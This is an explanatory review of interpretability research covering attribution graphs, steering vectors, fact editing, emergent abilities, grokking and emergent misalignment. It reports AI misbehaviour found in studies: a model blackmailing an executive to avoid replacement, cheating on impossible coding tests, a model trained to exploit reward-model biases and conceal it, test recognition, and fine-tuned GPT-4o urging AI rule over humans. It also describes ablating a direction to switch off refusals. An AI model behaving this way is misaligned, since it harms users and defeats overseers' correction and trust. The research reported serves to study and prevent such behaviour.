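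The most convincing test changed the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The swap should not have had this effect if the original answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The team could also substitute places that are not US states, but sometimes had to activate their features more strongly.

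These experiments show that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes. The interventions are also fairly blunt. The team changes whole groups of features at once, often pushing them to the opposite of their normal values, and typically reports the layer range where the effect is largest.

Ameisen and colleagues describe how a language model adds 36 and 59. One pathway computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, while another estimates the sum at about 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the wrong last one. The 8 is what adding 9 and 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two pathways are therefore fairly well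 established, but their details are less so.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement, and the cases they published are the successes. They add that even these cases cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Other researchers can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular open models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind present replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a task that other researchers had already partly explained, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later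 year. This is a sensible test because researchers can compare the graph with the earlier explanation.

More recently, Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, used published transcoders to map which features in two small Gemma 3 models tend to be active together, and compared the resulting networks with those in the brain. Such a map describes how a model is organised, but features can be active together without one causing the other. Researchers have also begun to trace circuits through ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues got a more favourable result for neurons, which suggests that training a dictionary may not always be worthwhile.

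### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, a graph cannot explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. For example, models complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" because some heads find earlier uses of the current word and copy what followed. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the later one more likely, which is easy to guess from the text.

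A multiple-choice question causes a more serious problem. When the model correctly answered that the Second World War ended in 1945, which was option B, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The team had to investigate further by hand to find features that mark the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". For the "Aunt Sally" behaviour, the newer method is a step back from earlier work on small models, which had explained it.

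Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. The team gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. This gap is worrying for safety research because unusual inputs are often the ones researchers most need to understand.

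The graphs also show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up about a person, researchers need to know what turned those features off. They can find out by comparing how the model processes a famous name and an invented one, but they first have to suspect that these features are involved.

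### Backups and rival explanations

Models can also compensate for damage, which makes experiments that remove a part harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reports that removing a whole attention layer caused another layer to have a larger effect.

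Such self-repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference, removing it would then lower the difference by only 0.6, which is still visible. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary training text in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected. They traced some of the self-repair to the rescaling step before the output. Removing a component can make the final stream smaller, so rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Small sets of neurons accounted for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues had guessed that models learn to compensate because training often switches off random components, but Rushing and Nanda still consider the reason a mystery.

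Because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed one, researchers have to distinguish between what a part does in the intact model and what happens without it. They need to know what it does in the intact model to explain a behaviour, but to eliminate the behaviour they need to know what happens once the part is removed and find the backups too.

Even without backups, several explanations can fit the same network. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check for "at least one, and not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both procedures give the same outputs, and patching does not always reveal which one a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can match a network's internal activity perfectly under patching tests. It also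 found that a single algorithm can match several different parts of the network equally well, and that more than one circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour without error.

How much this matters depends on the aim. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention of interest, either will do. Their predictions may still differ for unfamiliar inputs, so an explanation that passes every test may still fail on them. The results are a good reason to judge circuits by several criteria, as Wang and colleagues did, and to try to think of rival explanations before testing one.

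### Answers with thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token, but a long answer contains thousands, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works. At that rate, a 5,000-token answer would take at least 5,000 hours, and the graphs grow as the text gets longer. Automation would help. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automate part of the work, but has so far covered only short factual prompts in a small Gemma model.

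It is often unclear in advance which tokens matter most, so researchers can't easily limit their explanations to those. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so an unlikely choice early on can change everything that follows. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from a point where a model had just listed some top law schools. Of these, 42 percent advised the user to call 911 after witnessing a crime and 56 percent encouraged the user to vote. A graph can show why both continuations were likely, but not why a particular user saw one rather than the other, because that was chance.

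### Which questions are worth the effort

Circuit tracing is far too slow to monitor a model in use, whereas a probe can check every conversation with almost no extra computation. It is also poorly suited to showing that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they used their method and found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that none exists, because there is a significant chance they would have missed it.

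Tracing is easier to justify when someone needs to explain a specific, important behaviour and cannot guess the mechanism. Most people would not have guessed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, so they would not have known what to probe for. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a probe or a few patching experiments may be enough to test it.

Researchers can also use tracing to check a mechanism they already suspect. The model that brought up voting and 911 was a model organism that Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to keep quiet about it. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts they tried in chat format, but on only one of them without the format. One of the biases favored poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself, though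 the model had not been directly trained to write such poems. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that the model would start such a rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent. The team already knew about the hidden goal, so this was easier than a real audit.

Another of the biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph showed that the hidden goal contributed only weakly to this answer, even though the answer changed to vegetables when the team suppressed the same features. Training had also taught the model to suggest chocolate for almost any recipe, and ordinary cooking features contributed most to the answer.

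## What can be achieved by editing a model's activations?

Researchers edit activations either to test whether a representation causes a behaviour or to control the behaviour. Both aims use the same operations, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other. For example, suppressing the hidden-goal features changed the model's advice about soup but did not explain that advice.

An edit used to test a representation has to be specific. If it changes the model's behaviour by disrupting the computation in general, the researcher learns nothing about the representation. Researchers don't need to know why an edit works to use it for control, but it has to work on new inputs, do little other damage and compare well with methods that need fewer resources.

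### Adding and removing a direction

To steer a model, researchers need a steering vector. The simplest recipe, the difference in means, takes the average activation on examples with some property and subtracts the average on examples without it:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the activation h the other way. If French texts have an average activation of (3, 2) and English texts have one of (1, 2), the steering vector v is their difference, (2, 0). Steering the activation (1, 4) with α = 0.5 then gives (2, 4).

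Directional ablation removes a direction instead. For a direction v with a length of one,

h′ = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so ablation leaves (0, 4). Ablation removes exactly the activation's component along v, so it doesn't change an activation that has none. Subtracting a fixed amount would give that activation a negative component along v. In the best-known example, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating a single direction stopped models from refusing requests. This served both aims, because it supported the claim that refusal depends on one direction and gave anyone with access to a model's internals a way to switch refusal off.

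Directions are convenient for editing when information is spread across many neurons. In the earlier example, each of 400 neurons is more active on French text by a fifth of a standard deviation. Moving all 400 by that amount shifts their sum by 80 times a single neuron's standard deviation, while each neuron stays well within its normal range. To get the same shift from one neuron, a researcher would have to move it by 80 standard deviations, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. The advantage is smaller when individual neurons have clear meanings, which may be why Shone and Dunlap had success steering with neurons.

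Editing one feature can change others because their directions overlap. Suppose a second feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) then consists entirely of 5 units of that feature. Ablating (1, 0) still changes the activation to (0, 4), which scores only 3.2 on the second feature, so the edit has removed over a third of a feature it was not meant to change. Adding a direction also changes any feature that overlaps with it. A difference in means has the further problem that it includes everything else that differed between the two sets of examples. If the French texts were mostly legal contracts, adding the vector would make the model's output more legalistic as well as more French.

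### Vectors for character traits

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the difference in means to personality traits and called the results persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce contrasting sets of responses, and the vector is the difference between their average activations.

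Developers can use such a vector to track what further training does to a model. They run the model on the same prompts before and after training and compare the dot products of its activations with, say, the vector for flattery. A rise suggests that the model has become more likely to flatter, even if nobody has yet noticed it in the answers. Developers can then suppress the trait by subtracting the vector, but they have to do this every time the model runs because the change remains in the weights. The Anthropic researchers also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that training would move the weights less in that direction.

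Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and reported that they could combine the vectors arithmetically. If so, developers could adjust a model's character fairly easily, but they would need to check that changing one trait left the others alone. A study of emotions in Claude gives some reason to doubt that it would.

### Desperation, calm and blackmail

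In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used steering mainly as a causal test. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of topic and style. They studied how the model represents emotions and do not claim that it feels any.

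Their first test concerned preferences. The team asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating based on how often the model chose it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones. To test for causation, the team then added each of 35 emotion vectors while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the average rating of those activities by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between the vector's activation and the ratings.

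The team then tested an artificial scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the residual stream's typical size raised this to 72 percent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 percent.

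On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5 percent of runs when the "desperate" vector was strongly subtracted from its activations, and in about 70 percent when it was strongly added. In one of these tasks, the model steered towards desperation wrote calm, methodical reasoning before cheating, so someone reading only the text could not have seen what had changed.

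This is fairly strong causal evidence. Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, which general damage to the model would not explain. The team also derived the vectors from stories, without reference to blackmail or cheating, so they did not select the vectors for producing those behaviours. The evidence is weaker on why the unsteered model blackmails in 22 percent of runs. The "desperate" vector can push the model into blackmail, but this doesn't establish that it usually causes the blackmail in unsteered runs. The blackmail rate did fall to zero when the team subtracted the vector, which suggests that it does.

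The same vectors seem less attractive as a method of control because they have side effects. Adding "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to agree with users who were wrong. Subtracting "calm", "happy" or "loving" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed. Adding "loving" made the model encourage the belief, and subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and tell them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

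Effects also did not grow steadily with steering strength. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced the rate again, as the model instead told the whole company about the affair. Counting only blackmail attempts would have made this look like an improvement.

### Steering against a plain request

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with several kinds of training, on 500 concepts in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them made the overall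 score 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 1.5.

| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text of the request | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through an edit learned from examples | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one direction learned from examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along the direction of one latent | 0.165 |

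Prompting won easily. With the usual steering methods, stronger steering put more of the concept into the answer but made the model worse at following the instruction. LoReFT also changes activations and scored three times as high as the difference in means, so the scores don't show that activations are a poor place to intervene. The main difference is that LoReFT's edit is trained to produce good answers, while the difference in means only describes how two sets of texts differ. The difference in means is still useful for recognising a concept, and it was among the best methods in the benchmark's separate test of detection.

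The low score for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect poor choices of latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They chose latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and few other posts, and that also seemed able to influence the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. With these changes, the latents performed close to LoRA, a common training method that learns a small addition to the weights, but not as well as prompting.

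This improves the case for dictionaries only somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they showed that some latents are good for steering, but not that a developer will find one for whatever concept they need. They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable in a scientific comparison of representations, but a developer choosing a tool has no reason to discount the advantage.

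Steering is also less predictable in individual cases than the averages suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned each latent separately because they did not expect one strength to suit them all. In the blackmail test, 28 percent of runs with "desperate" added still contained no blackmail, and the seven programming tasks differed in how readily the model cheated. A vector with the right average effect can therefore fail on an important input, so anyone relying on one needs to measure how often it fails, as they would for a probe.

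### The facts that could be edited almost anywhere

The history of editing facts in a model's weights suggests that knowing more about where a model stores something does not produce better edits. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues first located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of the prompt. In one example, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001, and restoring the right MLP activations recovers much of it. On average, the largest effects came from MLPs in the early to middle layers.

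They then built an editing method, ROME, around this finding. It treats an MLP's output weights W as a memory. The neurons' values k at the subject's position serve as a key, and Wk is what the memory returns. To make it return a different output t, a simplified version of the method changes the weights to

W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The input k now produces exactly t. For another subject with key x, the output changes in proportion to the dot product k·x, so the side effects again depend on how much the two keys overlap. The full method uses statistics about other subjects to limit these side effects.

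ROME did well on thousands of invented facts. Its edits carried over to rephrased prompts and left the model's answers about other subjects mostly unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-J repeat the new fact every time, but the model then also gave wrong answers to nearly 90 percent of prompts about similar subjects. ROME's edits generalised best when Meng and colleagues made them around the layers that tracing had identified, which they took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

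In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the editing method ROME works best on each fact at the layers where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and many appeared to be stored outside the layers that people usually edited. At layer 6, the standard choice for editing, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

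Those percentages need careful interpretation. The edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96 percent, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The high scores also make the result more striking, because researchers could overwrite a fact at nearly any layer, whether or not tracing had found it there. This is likely because all layers share the residual stream, so an edit can write "Portland" into the stream strongly enough to outweigh "Seattle" while leaving the original memory in place.

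Hase and colleagues then tried four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing results helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, instead applies ROME at a software package's default layer.

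### A successful edit as evidence

The same problem affects edits to activations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examines an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method uses probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separate true from false answers, then adds a difference-in-means vector at those heads. When Wang and Veitch repeated this on a 7-billion-parameter model, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

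They then replaced the difference in means with an edit trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as training all the heads' output weights, and it often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough on their own, although none had stood out in the probing. The original comparison had favoured the chosen heads because a crude edit works better where a simple average separates the examples well. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage when the model only ranked fixed answers, so they may have a special connection to the model's knowledge. The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly old model, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the general inference from "editing here works" to "the behaviour is located here".

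This criticism mostly does not apply to the emotion vectors, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not train them to produce the behaviours they tested. The more freedom researchers have to optimise an edit for a result, the less they learn from getting it. To test a causal claim, they should therefore fix the direction in advance, using separate data, and compare it with edits of the same size elsewhere. They should optimise the edit as much as they can if their goal is to control the model.

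Explaining a behaviour and controlling it can thus require different knowledge. To explain why the model answers "Seattle", a researcher has to know which parts supply the answer without intervention. To change the answer, an engineer needs a place where a new signal will override the original one, and there may be many such places that play no part in the original computation. Understanding can still help with control. For example, someone who wants to delete dangerous knowledge permanently probably does need to find every place that stores it, because overriding it doesn't remove it.

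### When to edit, and when to ask or train

For most everyday changes, developers should first try a prompt and then further training. In 2025, OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o because it had become too flattering. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by improving the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at the model's activations. Potts co-authored the steering benchmark and advocates interpretability research, so he had no obvious motive to play down its contribution.

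Editing activations makes more sense when a behaviour is easy to capture with contrasting prompts but hard to train away. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that training or better data is often enough, but that suitable data can be very difficult to construct. In their example, the best way to stop a model from recognising that it was in a test was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts. It worked better than sparse autoencoders, and the researchers who used it had a very incomplete understanding of the model. Steering is also useful for experiments because researchers can vary its strength continuously and reverse it, which they can't do as neatly with a prompt.

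The DeepMind team warns that the hard part is verifying that an edit changed the behaviour for the intended reason and not as a side effect. If a model misbehaves more after an edit, the edit may have uncovered a tendency the model already had or created a new one. Comparing the vector's effects with those of random vectors of the same size would reveal general disruption, but not the side effects of a vector like "calm", which has a specific effect on several behaviours at once. Developers therefore also have to measure the behaviours they did not mean to change.

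## How do abilities that appear during training change what must be explained?

Steering and ablation act on an existing model. Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and how further training will change its behaviour. Both are hard to predict because training produces many abilities and traits that nobody planned.

Researchers call such abilities and traits "emergent", but they use the word in three senses. In interpretability, it often refers to mechanisms that nobody designed, such as the Fourier transforms in the network that learned clock arithmetic. A task usually has several solutions, so researchers want to predict which mechanism will form, and when. In research on scaling, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Developers want to predict these abilities so they can prepare safeguards before a model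 can, say, help with cyberattacks. In "emergent misalignment", the word refers to a broad trait that results from narrow training, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts recommending crimes. Researchers want to predict how training data will change a model's behavior outside the task that the data cover.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models performed at about chance level until they reached a certain size and then did much better. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. Experts could misjudge how larger models would perform. With one example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the architecture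 or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but three times as many parameters, later did better than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that such jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the answer only counts when every token is right, then

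accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, raising the probability that each token is correct from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 raises accuracy from 11 to 35 and then 60 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2 to 1 and then 0.5. At a probability of 0.5, only about 1 answer in 1,000 is fully correct, so the model would usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability at all.

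Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they scored only fully correct answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

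Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance, as the explanation implies, but this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise. They also pointed to multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer where errors can accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answered this second point. When they scored a Google model's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, the jumps disappeared there too.

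The objection refutes the claim that models change abruptly whenever a score does, but it does less to solve the forecasting problem. The strict score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smoother measure helps developers only if they choose it in advance and know how it relates to the ability they care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure should still count as emergent, but that is mostly a question about what "emergent" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

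Some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. It used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, each run with different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten did, but at different times. In runs that learned the task, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

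The p^L argument can't explain this, because the answer was a single token and the measure was continuous. But the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a rise over several hundred steps would also look like a jump. The result also suggests how abrupt learning can produce a smooth average. If each run jumps at a random time, the average over many runs rises gradually, but a developer who trains a large model only once doesn't see that average.

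To find what had changed inside the model, Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and patched them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. On the repetition task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy from an earlier match, a combination that was already well known.

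### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how this pair of heads forms. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer writes into each token's residual stream which token came before it, so the stream at "sat" records that "cat" preceded it. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "sat" and raises its score as the next token. The later head is called an induction head. It works on sequences of random tokens, so it cannot be relying on memorised phrases. Induction heads also explain why models complete "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" has appeared earlier in the text.

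The team wanted to know how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. They measured it as

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra context. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared within a short period early on, just as induction heads formed. The training loss showed only a bump at that point. Someone watching the loss alone could have seen that something had happened but not that the model had acquired a general ability to use context.

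To check that the two events were causally linked, the researchers changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form. The improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers claimed only that induction heads might account for most in-context learning there. They had explained the jump after it happened, but had no way to predict when the next one would come.

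### The network that memorised first

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that made progress for much longer before its test score improved. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

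The team worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding numbers then means turning around a circle, as with the days of the week. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

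sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network avoids this by adding waves with five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

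Removing any of these five frequencies from the output made the network considerably worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent, which is strong evidence that the explanation is right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later replicated the result.

Nanda and colleagues used the explanation to build two measures of progress. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it is low when the trigonometric algorithm works. The excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs, so it is low when the network can still answer from memory. They found three phases:

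| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, the network was building the general algorithm, but its test loss barely moved because the memorised answers were still interfering with the output. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it was working, the network could lose those answers without performing worse. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

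The researchers could not have used either measure to forecast the jump during training, because they needed the finished network to learn which five frequencies to track. They say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. They also could not have worked out what to track from the task alone. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

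### From toy networks to large models

Developmental interpretability seeks measures of this kind that do not require knowing the mechanism first. Barez and colleagues describe its aim as explaining mathematically how a model's representations and abilities emerge over training. They distinguish this from forecasting how a future model will behave, although improving such forecasts is an obvious use for it.

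Its best-known measure is the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It describes how tightly the training data constrain a model's weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings near the trained model whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε only when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. Each additional weight that the data constrain in the same way adds another ½, and a weight that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore means the weights can vary a lot with little effect on the loss, which makes the solution simpler in effect. Two models can have the same loss but different coefficients, and a change in the coefficient during training can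 reveal a new stage that the loss does not show.

In small transformers the method has worked fairly well. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that earlier researchers had found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common patterns, after which previous-token heads began to form, followed by induction heads. The researchers could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage, so the measure can detect a change without identifying it.

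*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that going further is difficult because large language models have no independently established mechanism against which researchers could check the measure. It is also unclear whether the theory adds much. Close to a trained network, any estimate of λ depends on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, plus some corrections, so researchers have to compute the steepness separately to see whether λ adds any information.

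None of this yet lets researchers predict when a large model will gain a particular ability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic about the long run but calls the training of large models "more alchemy than science".

### How insecure code changed a model's character

The effects of a short round of further training can also be hard to predict, even though most of the model is already in place. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that few people had expected, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated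 to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. When fine-tuned, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. Because the code in the second control was identical, the content of the answers cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program presumably means harm.

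In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what changed inside GPT-4o when it was fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

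The strongest of the ten latents was named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it activates mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents activate on sarcasm.

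Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Becoming more like a bad character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this, because the model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer and had no bad answers to imitate. A single score contains too little information to teach a new character, so the model probably already had one.

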